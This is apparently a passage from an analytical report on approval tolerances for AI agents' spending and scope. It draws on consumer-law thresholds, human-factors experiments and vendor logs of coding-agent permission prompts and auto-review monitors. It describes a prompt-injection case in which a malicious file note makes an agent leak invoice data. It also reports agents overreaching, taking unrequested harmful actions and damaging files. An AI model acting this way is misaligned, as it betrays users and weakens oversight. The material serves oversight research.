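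Of all these rules, this comes closest to a tolerance that an agent's user could set. The two options behave differently because the range stays fixed, while the other option compares each payment with the previous month's. Suppose an electricity payment starts at $100. A customer with a range of $80 to $120 gets a notice when it reaches $136. A customer who agreed to notice of changes above $20 gets none if the payment rises to $118, then $136, then $154, because each step is only $18. The official commentary requires a range that the customer could anticipate, such as one reflecting a gas bill's usual variation, which might run from the lowest summer bill to the highest winter one.

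The customer can stop a payment by telling the bank at least three business days beforehand, which leaves roughly a week to react to a notice. If the customer does nothing, the payment goes through. Under the mortgage rule, by contrast, a lender may not charge for an appraisal until the borrower has seen the Loan Estimate and expressed an intent to proceed. Silence does not count as intent, even if the lender warned that it would treat silence as a yes.

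Enforcement also has a gap. According to the CFPB, a bank does not break the rule if the business taking the money fails to send its notice. The bank can see that the amount has changed, but it does not have to step in.

### The 8% rule for package travel

The EU's Package Travel Directive of 2015 covers holidays that combine services such as flights and a hotel. If the organizer raises the total price by more than 8%, the traveler may cancel without a fee. On a €2,000 holiday, the traveler must accept a permitted increase of €150 but can refuse one of €170.

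An organizer can raise the price, even by less than 8%, only if the contract reserves that right and gives the traveler a matching right to reductions. The increase must come from changes in fuel costs, taxes or fees set by third parties, or exchange rates, and not from a wish for more profit. The organizer must also explain the calculation at least 20 days before departure. A tolerance for an agent could likewise depend on the cause, allowing an 8% increase for a higher fare but none for an upgrade.

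When an increase exceeds 8%, the organizer sets a reasonable deadline for the traveler to answer and states what will happen if they don't. National law determines that consequence, so the same directive can require something close to renewed consent in one country but little more than notice in another.

The limit may also discourage increases just above it. If costs justify a 9% increase, an organizer may raise the price by only 8% and absorb the rest rather than give every customer a chance to cancel. This bunching would be harmless unless the organizer raised the initial price to make up for it.

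### Why some rules allow no tolerance

When a person in the EU approves an online payment, the bank generally has to produce an authentication code tied to the exact amount and payee. Under technical standards the European Commission adopted in 2017, changing either one invalidates the code, and the payer must authenticate again.

The purpose is to stop fraud. A criminal who changes the payee can steal the whole sum without altering the amount, so the loss doesn't depend on the size of the change. A tolerance is useful when honest estimates vary, but here the exact amount is known before the payment, and software can easily check whether it has changed.

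When the final price is unknown, as with a hotel deposit, the payer can approve an exact amount for the bank to block on the card. The approved amount then includes the allowance instead of having it added on top, and a payment mandate for an agent could do the same by setting a maximum price. EU law also entitles payers to a refund if they authorized a payment without an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected.

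A rule can forbid any change to what the payer approved and still let the bank process some payments without asking the payer. A bank may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, within limits on their running total or number, and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee.

Under section 9884.9 of California's Business and Professions Code, a car repairer may not charge more than the estimate without the customer's oral or written consent. The repairer must get that consent after discovering that the estimate is too low and before doing the extra work, so a signature at the start agreeing to "any necessary repairs" would not be enough. The repairer also has to record who agreed, when, and to what extra cost.

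Suppose a mechanic estimates $600 for new brakes and then finds a worn part that costs $20. Under the p × L rule, the mechanic should probably replace it without calling the customer, but the rule depends on the agent being loyal. A mechanic earns more by finding more to fix, and the customer usually can't tell whether the part was worn. With a 10% tolerance, a dishonest mechanic could add $60 to every such job. The mortgage rule's zero tolerance for a lender's own fees fits this explanation, since the lender sets those fees and keeps the money.

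Zero tolerance also leaves mechanics some discretion. They can fit the $20 part without calling the customer if they don't charge for it, so they can decide whether skipping the call is worth $20. They gain nothing from fitting unnecessary parts, because they pay for those parts themselves.

### A number or a judgment about what matters

The US government is considering whether to keep the fixed numbers in its mortgage disclosure rules. In a March 2026 executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the CFPB to consider replacing the timing rules with a "materiality-based standard" that would reduce closing delays. Under such a standard, a change would presumably trigger a new wait only if it mattered to the borrower. The bureau asked for public comment on July 9, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Requests Information on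 Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026). *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports the bureau's concern that the waits and tolerances may complicate lenders' work and delay closings.

In the National Consumer Law Center's *Response to CFPB's Request for Information Regarding Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), consumer groups objected that each side would interpret "material" in its own interest. Lenders and the investors who buy their loans would write different internal guidelines, and small lenders would suffer most because they are least able to bear the legal risk. The groups added that before 1980, borrowers and lenders often went to court over which disclosure errors were material, until Congress defined the term to give lenders certainty.

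The history is the strongest part of this argument, and Europe's history is similar. The EU's 1990 package travel directive let travelers withdraw after a "significant" change to terms such as the price, and the 2015 directive added the 8% figure. Fixed numbers give odd results at the edges, since nobody would decide differently because an APR moved by 0.13 of a point instead of 0.12. But both sides, and software, can calculate in advance whether a change requires fresh consent. An agent told to ask about "material" changes would have to decide which changes are material, even though it may be the party with an interest in continuing.

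The House of Representatives' *Home Affordability Through Mortgage Simplification Act* (2026), a draft by Representative Scott Fitzgerald, is presented as a materiality test but still relies on a set number. It would restart the waiting period only if the interest rate rose by more than 0.125 percentage points, the product changed, or the lender added a prepayment penalty. Because the test uses the interest rate rather than the APR, higher fees alone would no longer restart the wait. As drafted, the clause amends the waiting period for reverse mortgages, though the sponsor probably means it to apply more widely.

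The draft would also allow total closing costs, excluding the lender's own charges, to exceed the estimate by $500 or 5% of third-party fees, whichever is greater. For a borrower with $1,000 of fees in the present 10% group, the permitted increase would go from $100 to $500. If those fees were above $5,000, the new limit would be lower than the present one. This comparison is rough because the draft's total includes charges that now have either zero tolerance or no fixed limit. The draft keeps zero tolerance for the lender's own charges, except for documented clerical errors of up to $25.

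### Whether the notices changed anything

A legal text is good evidence that lawmakers adopted a number and attached a consequence to it. It can show who must act and what legal effect silence has, but it provides little evidence of whether the number is sensible or whether businesses comply.

The National Consumer Law Center quotes comments on compliance that people in the mortgage business sent to the CFPB. A South Carolina closing attorney complained that lenders issue Closing Disclosures before settling the final figures. Another commenter, apparently a title agent, said lenders send a "dummy" disclosure that is rarely close to the final one. If this is common, the three-day wait often begins with the wrong numbers, and the borrower sees the right ones at signing. But an advocacy group selected these few comments to support stronger enforcement, so they cannot show how common the practice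 is.

The CFPB published an assessment of its mortgage disclosure rule in 2020, five years after the new forms came into use. It found that the forms helped people locate key information, compare the first disclosure with the final one, and compare offers from different lenders. The evidence on whether people understood their loans better was mixed but leaned positive, and the evidence on whether they shopped around more was inconclusive. The bureau therefore had stronger evidence that borrowers could notice a change than that they acted on it.

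The assessment also found that about 62% of loans had at least one revised Loan Estimate and about 49% had at least one corrected Closing Disclosure. Requiring a new waiting period after every correction would therefore delay a large share of home purchases, which is a practical argument for some tolerance.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the eighth-of-a-point threshold, because the rule introduced new forms, waiting periods and fee limits at the same time. Researchers could use loan records to compare how often borrowers withdrew or renegotiated when the APR rose by slightly less than an eighth of a point and when it rose by slightly more. They would first need to check whether loans bunch just below the threshold, since a lender that wants to close on schedule can trim a fee to keep the APR within the limit.

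## Laboratory experiments on approving automated actions

In automation research, "management by exception" usually means that a system goes ahead unless a person vetoes it, whereas in PRINCE2 an exception sends the decision to the board. The table shows how both meanings, and management by consent, apply to the conference trip with an approved price of £400 and a tolerance of 5%.

| Arrangement | Trip rises to £418 | Trip rises to £440 | User doesn't answer at £440 |
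|---|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | Agent asks | Agent asks | No booking |
| Action unless vetoed | Agent gives notice | Agent gives notice | Agent books |
| PRINCE2-style tolerance | Agent books | Agent asks | No booking |

A tolerance lets the agent act freely up to a limit and requires management by consent above it, meaning the agent must wait for the user's approval. If the user has only a veto, the agent spends their money when they don't answer, even though they may not have seen the notice. Requiring consent avoids this problem, but users can still click "yes" without noticing that something is wrong. Most of the experiments below measure how often they do.

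### Consent compared with a veto

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent, and action unless vetoed. Twelve people worked under all three while supervising one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft that were looking for targets. The automated advice was always right for some of them and right 95% of the time for the others. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives, but its effect on workload depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the advice. With only twelve operators and so few wrong suggestions, the experiment is weak evidence of how often people catch a wrong suggestion.

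Airline pilots also prefer consent. In a survey of 206 pilots, the most common reason they gave for this preference was control. Their preference shifted toward the veto arrangement when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. Later experiments found that pilots used the consent step badly under time pressure.

### Approvers catch what the display shows them

Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, had nine airline pilots fly simulated descents into airports in the northeastern United States. On each flight, air traffic control sent five changes to the route, two of them wrong, and the pilot could accept or reject each one. Pilots caught 96% of the 83 changes that would have taken them into bad weather, but only 55% of the 52 routing errors. In one routing error, the controller told a pilot bound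 for Washington National to expect runway 13, which that airport does not have. Weather radar showed the storms on the pilots' screens, but pilots had to remember or look up the runways.

The display also affected how quickly pilots noticed a problem. When the new route appeared on the map that showed the weather, they immediately rejected every route into a storm. When it came as text or by voice, they immediately rejected only 52% and 56% of such routes, respectively, although they caught nearly all the rest before the end of the procedure.

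People who approve an AI agent's actions also do better when they can see more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in one of the files leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so only someone who remembers the restriction and knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

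The experiment had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four displays. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions the user had forbidden.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Plus exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
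| Plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing them better may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement made no difference when the problem depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either display.

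With the better information, people took about twice as long to decide as with the short description, and they rejected slightly more legitimate requests. An agent that showed this much for every action would soon tire its user, so there is a case for keeping the full display for breaches.

These results also affect how large a tolerance should be. Under the decision rule that allows for reviewers' mistakes, a user who is right 95% of the time should have a tolerance of about 15% on the £400 trip if an interruption costs £3. People in this experiment made the right decision 81% of the time with the best display and 68% with the short description. At those accuracy rates, the tolerance rises to about 21% and 27% respectively, if the chance of refusal rises evenly between overruns of 15% and 30%. These figures are only illustrative, since a price rise is presumably easier to judge than a hidden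 data leak. Still, there is less reason to interrupt users with a prompt that gives them less information.

### When the automation does more than the person asked

In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter (1999) look more closely at which problems pilots miss, and separate goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an unexpected way.

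In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents each. Every descent contained a different conflict, and the automation needed the pilot's consent before it acted. Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead. They missed implementation conflicts particularly often, especially when the automation did more than they expected. The abstract gives no detection rates, so the size of these differences is unclear.

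A review by Olson (2001), *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of such an extra action. When a pilot changes the landing runway in some flight computers, the computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. The deletion makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is moving to a parallel runway, where air traffic control still expects the pilot to keep to the limits. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check whether the automation did what they asked, and few look for changes they had no reason to expect.

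An agent's user could make the same mistake. If the agent asks to switch to a cheaper hotel, the user will probably check the price and location but is less likely to notice that the new booking is nonrefundable.

People often agree when an agent openly proposes an action beyond its assigned tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things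 and reading private data.

| Who decided what to ask about | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | $12 travel insurance | $25 lounge pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18.0 | 40.3% | 35% | 32% |
| A language model | 10.0 | 46.1% | 50% | 39% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 61% | 61% |

Setting rules did not make people stricter. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps a user who has set a rule feels already protected. The comparison is less reliable than a fully randomized one because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, and people in that group saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask".

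The group with the language model is more relevant to tolerances. The model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, seven of which concerned unrequested actions, but people in this group approved about as many unrequested actions as people who saw every prompt. Management by exception assumes that an approver who is asked less often will look harder at each case, which did not happen in this experiment.

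Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, but a traveler may want $12 insurance, and approving it would then be real consent. The study is better evidence that people readily accept additions than that they accept harmful ones.

### Time pressure and trust

Simulator work and older decision research suggest why hurried approvers miss things. According to Olson's review, people under time pressure use less of the available information, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and tend to stick with one strategy. A hurried user might check only the total, the figure an agent can most easily keep within tolerance by booking something worse.

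Work that leaves no attention for the decision may have a similar effect. In Hahn and Hansman's experiment, pilots who typed a new route into the flight computer themselves caught 42% of routing errors, compared with 64% when the computer loaded it for them, though there were too few errors to confirm the difference statistically. In a simulator study that Olson describes, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state with automatic loading. They were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to an altitude above them, and when the aircraft climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Automation may free pilots to think about the route while leaving them less aware of details such as altitude. Similarly, a user who has delegated a trip to an agent may remember the destination but not how much the agent has already spent.

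The evidence on trust is less consistent. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots who trusted air traffic control highly were worse at detecting conflicts, as one would expect if they assumed its instructions were sound. But low trust in the automation was also associated with poor detection. Pilots who distrusted the automation may have spent their effort watching the wrong part of it, though the dissertation's abstract does not explain this result. Telling users to trust an agent less might therefore not make them better at checking it.

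People can also trust a plan just because it looks reasonable. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent. Three of the agent's plans were flawed. Participants who could not edit the plans distrusted the flawed ones only 3% to 21% of the time. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. That flaw would be hard to see without knowing how the agent turned steps into actions, although a tutorial had explained this.

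Letting people edit the plans slightly improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans worse, and success at setting an alarm fell from 92% to about 79%. Approving each step as the agent worked helped on one task, a trip to Japan for which the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate there rose from about 5% to only 22%. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are out of date. The finding about plausible plans may hold for longer, because a better model's mistakes could be even harder to spot.

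None of these studies isolates the effect of a good track record. Olson measured trust in controllers and automation, and He and colleagues' participants saw only six plans. A hundred faultless bookings might plausibly make a user careless about the next one, but showing this would take an experiment that varied the agent's earlier performance. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that lapses in oversight often occurred without the user's awareness. Drawing on interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

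### How far the results carry over to a user and a bill

None of these experiments tested a numerical tolerance or asked people to approve a price that exceeded one. The pilots were trained professionals who had to decide within seconds or minutes. An agent's user may have hours, which should help, but the user has no training and may be doing something else.

The share of bad proposals was also unrealistically high: two in five for Hahn and Hansman's pilots, half in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and seven in 18 in Yan's. People who see a bad proposal every few minutes have reason to stay alert. With an agent that is nearly always right, they may well miss a larger share of the bad proposals than these experiments suggest.

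### What to put in an exception report, and when to send it

The findings still suggest that an agent should add to a PRINCE2-style exception report by repeating the user's original limits, which the user may have forgotten, and listing everything that would change, including changes nobody asked about. For the conference trip, the report might read: "You approved £400 and allowed up to £420. I have spent £150 on the train. The hotel now costs £290, which would bring the total to £440, and you could no longer cancel it for free. A hotel 20 minutes farther away would bring the total to £410."

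Recommendations need some care because people may follow bad ones. In an experiment mentioned in Olson's review, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that ignored where bad weather was heading. The best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment described the effect of an action without calling it a violation, which left the judgment to the reviewer. An agent could likewise set out the options before saying which one it prefers, although nobody seems to have tested whether the order matters.

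A clearer report could also make users overconfident. Hossain and colleagues raise this risk, citing *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence. Linking each claim to its evidence, such as the hotel's own page, would at least let doubtful users check it.

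The results on time pressure support PRINCE2's rule that a forecast is enough to trigger a report. An agent that reports as soon as it expects to reach £440 gives the user longer to think than one that waits until the payment page, where the price may expire in ten minutes. If the agent can reserve a refundable room, it could do so before asking, provided the user has allowed such holds. The message should then give the cancellation deadline and say that the agent will cancel if it gets no reply, so that the user doesn't end up buying the room by not answering.

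## What logs of deployed agents show about approvals

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the bad proposals and participants had little to lose. Usage logs record what people do with their own work, but nobody has marked the bad requests in advance. The best logs come from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Most published figures come from the companies that sell these agents: Anthropic (Claude Code), OpenAI (Codex) and Cursor.

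### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions followed from start to finish and a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they used Claude to classify them.

At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. They could also interrupt a turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

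| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Many experienced users had moved from management by consent to letting the agent act unless they vetoed it. Anthropic interprets their more frequent interruptions as a sign that they were still watching. That is plausible, but users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day.

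People can veto an agent's action only if they are paying attention. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. People also seem to supervise hard tasks less closely. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones.

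### How often the agent asks

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. According to Anthropic, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, reports different results. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 4.5%. The two studies cover different people and periods and may count questions differently, so it isn't clear which is more typical. But a developer can't assume that an agent will ask often enough without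 a rule for when to ask.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Users mostly objected after the agent had finished a turn. That works for code because a developer can discard it, and only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in what users saved to their projects. It would not work for a nonrefundable hotel booking, because the money would already be spent.

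### What the approval rates count

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 97% excludes the least cautious sessions, because 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

Auto mode has a second AI model check actions in place of the user. OpenAI and Cursor have similar systems, both called Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what happens to 10,000 typical actions inside OpenAI:

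- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, a closed-off area where Codex may work freely, and need no approval.
- 720 would cross its boundary, so the reviewing model checks them.
- The model approves 713 of these and refuses seven.
- After four of the refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

This is management by exception, with a model deciding which requests reach the user. Without it, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three.

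Cursor's figures are harder to compare because each has a different denominator. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. By contrast, they report that some enterprise customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

If each chat had five reviewed actions, each with an independent 4% chance of being blocked, about 18% of chats would include a block. If only 7% include an interruption, the agent must usually find another way without involving the user. At a 40% block rate, 92% of such chats would include a block, so the improvement could be large. But Cursor reports the 40% rate only for some customers, whose rules may have been unusually strict.

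### Harmless requests or inattentive users

A 97% approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless, in which case even a careful person would approve nearly all of them. It could also mean that people have stopped reading the requests, in which case they would approve a harmful one almost as readily.

The approval rate alone doesn't show what share of bad requests users catch. Users approve 97% of requests if 3% are bad and they catch them all, but also if 30% are bad and they catch a tenth of them.

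A company could check whether users read requests before approving them by comparing approval rates across levels of risk, since people who read should approve fewer dangerous commands than routine ones. It could also measure how long each decision takes, because nobody can read a long command in half a second. It could show users a random sample of the actions they had approved, explain what each one did, and ask whether they would approve it again. The most direct test is to plant a request that any attentive person would refuse.

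Anthropic commissioned a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the rate may also fall because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

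The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But each tester saw one bad request among many ordinary ones, which made the test more realistic than the laboratory experiments in that respect. The rarity of bad requests may partly explain why the testers did so much worse than the people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who refused 45% of bad requests even with a short description, though the tasks were too different to be sure.

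There is also good evidence that most requests are harmless. OpenAI's reviewing model examines every request that reaches it and still approves 99%. If real users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and refused nothing else, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all prompts were dangerous, which is hard to believe. Most refused commands are presumably safe but unwanted.

Both interpretations are probably right. Because nearly all requests are harmless, people learn to stop reading them and then miss the few harmful ones.

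### People look harder at plans

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The 39% is the most encouraging figure for re-approval, because an exception report is more like a plan than a request to run one command. Like a plan, it comes less often than a permission prompt, describes the whole task and gives the user something to change.

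The gap may exaggerate how much more carefully people read plans. Someone who asks for a plan probably intends to revise it, and "reject" may be the usual way to request a change. People who read a proposal may also defer to it. In a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) found that 86% of the time the analysts chose the option the agent had been told to favor.

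Surveys suggest that people who review an agent's work carefully can still be careless about its approval requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked 202 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully, though people probably overestimate how careful they are.

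The wording of prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files; some reports involved both. A prompt to run setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. These reports can't be used to estimate how often damage occurs, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

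### Kind and risk, but not drift

These products request approval mainly based on the type of action the agent is about to take. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares their triggers. Some request approval before every action, some when the agent would leave the sandbox or needs wider permissions, and some when it has a plan ready.

In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, reading files and editing them inside the project needed no check. A reviewing model checked most other actions against more than twenty rules, such as rules against deleting stored data or sending it outside the company.

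Under such rules, an agent that a user expected to change four files could change 400 without triggering a question, as long as they were all in the project. It could also take ten times as long as expected. A tolerance would flag both, if somebody had recorded what the user approved.

None of these vendors reports how far a run deviates from an approved cost, time or scope. For Auto-review, OpenAI lists monitoring how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or refuses, the delay this adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. Baumann and colleagues record tokens (the units of text that a model processes), cost and time. They found that sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code cost a median of $2.71 per 100 saved lines, compared with $0.92 when the developer and agent both contributed. But they have no approved figure to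 compare these with, so nobody can tell whether $2.71 was more than the developer expected.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers' coding agents cost as much as $23,000 a day.

In Anthropic's February study, 17% of interruptions of Claude Code came because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive", which is the closest thing to evidence about time overruns. If users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, they interrupt for this reason in roughly one turn in 65 to 120. Some of those users presumably had a limit in mind that they had never told the agent.

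Auto mode has one numerical trigger for escalation. Claude Code hands the decision back to the user if the reviewing model refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The 20-refusal limit works like PRINCE2's limit for a whole project, because it catches problems too spread out to trigger the shorter limit. However, both limits count only refusals, so an agent can go far over budget without triggering either if the reviewer allows its actions.

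The reviewer also has to judge whether an action is within the scope of what the user agreed to. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had already agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. An approved plan with explicit limits would reduce how much the reviewer has to infer about what the user agreed to.

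To study tolerances, a company would need to log the approved figure, the agent's forecast as it worked, any question the agent asked, the user's answer and the final result. With enough of these records, the company could estimate how often users refuse a 10% or 30% overrun, which is the probability p in the decision rule. It would still have to check that users had read the question.

### The limits of coding data

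Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all published these figures while promoting a system that replaces most human approvals, so each had a reason to show that people review badly or that its own system reviews well. The planted-command test is still fairly strong evidence, because it gave people and auto mode the same commands. A comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

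Later approval rates will be hard to compare with these. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and its *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for new versions of Claude Code in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. People who still see a prompt for most actions will increasingly be those who chose to, and they may read the prompts more carefully than the average user did before.

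Coding mistakes are also unusually easy to catch and undo, because a developer can run the code to see whether it works and restore an earlier version if it doesn't. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample from its customers' agents, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. An agent that books travel would take irreversible actions much more often, and its users could not rely on correcting it afterwards.

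On the other hand, users might read a question about a hotel's price more carefully than the testers read their commands, especially if the agent rarely asked one.

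## Tests of whether agents can forecast costs and keep to a budget

How often an agent interrupts the user under a tolerance depends partly on how well it estimates costs. If the baseline is too low, ordinary work looks like an overrun, and if the forecast is poor, the agent asks for re-approval late or not at all. The user also needs a truthful report to decide what to do. Researchers have tested these estimates, forecasts and reports, mostly on coding agents and with costs measured in tokens, which determine what users pay for the agent's own work. The price of something the agent buys, such as a hotel room, is usually easier to know in advance.

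### Estimates before the work starts

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested eight models, none of them current, on 500 real software problems. Each agent could look through the code before predicting how many tokens it would need. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39, so the predictions explained at most about 15% of the variation between problems. All eight models underestimated. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

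Agents err in the other direction when they forecast time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs with no limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times | 66% |
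| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times | 83% |

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) likewise found estimates four to seven times too long.

These errors would make a tolerance less reliable in different ways. An agent would keep asking for re-approval on jobs that are going normally if its cost baseline is too low, and would hardly ever ask if its time baseline is too high. For example, an agent that forecasts 15 minutes for a job that normally takes five could take three times as long as usual without breaching its tolerance.

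A trial run gives a better baseline for an agent's costs than a guess. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 on five coding tasks, varying the instructions and the effort setting. Predictions for a new task based only on the other four were typically off by 161%. One trial run, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, but Smékal still had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the average cost in 90% of the settings. Five tasks is a small sample, and an agent can't do a trial run of some actions, such as making a nonrefundable booking.

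### False alarms from normal variation

Costs also vary when the same agent repeats the same task. Smékal repeated each setting 15 times and found a typical spread of 1.34, so about two thirds of the runs of a $1 job would cost between $0.75 and $1.34. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times per model. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the difference was a factor of 30. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which repeated tasks ten times, warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise.

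Suppose an agent's cost estimates are right on average, and the actual costs vary around them in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25% of the estimate. A 10% tolerance is then only 0.4 standard deviations, so about 34% of runs will exceed it even when nothing is wrong. Reducing this to 5% requires a tolerance of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 41%. On a job estimated at $400, the agent could then spend about $564 without asking for re-approval.

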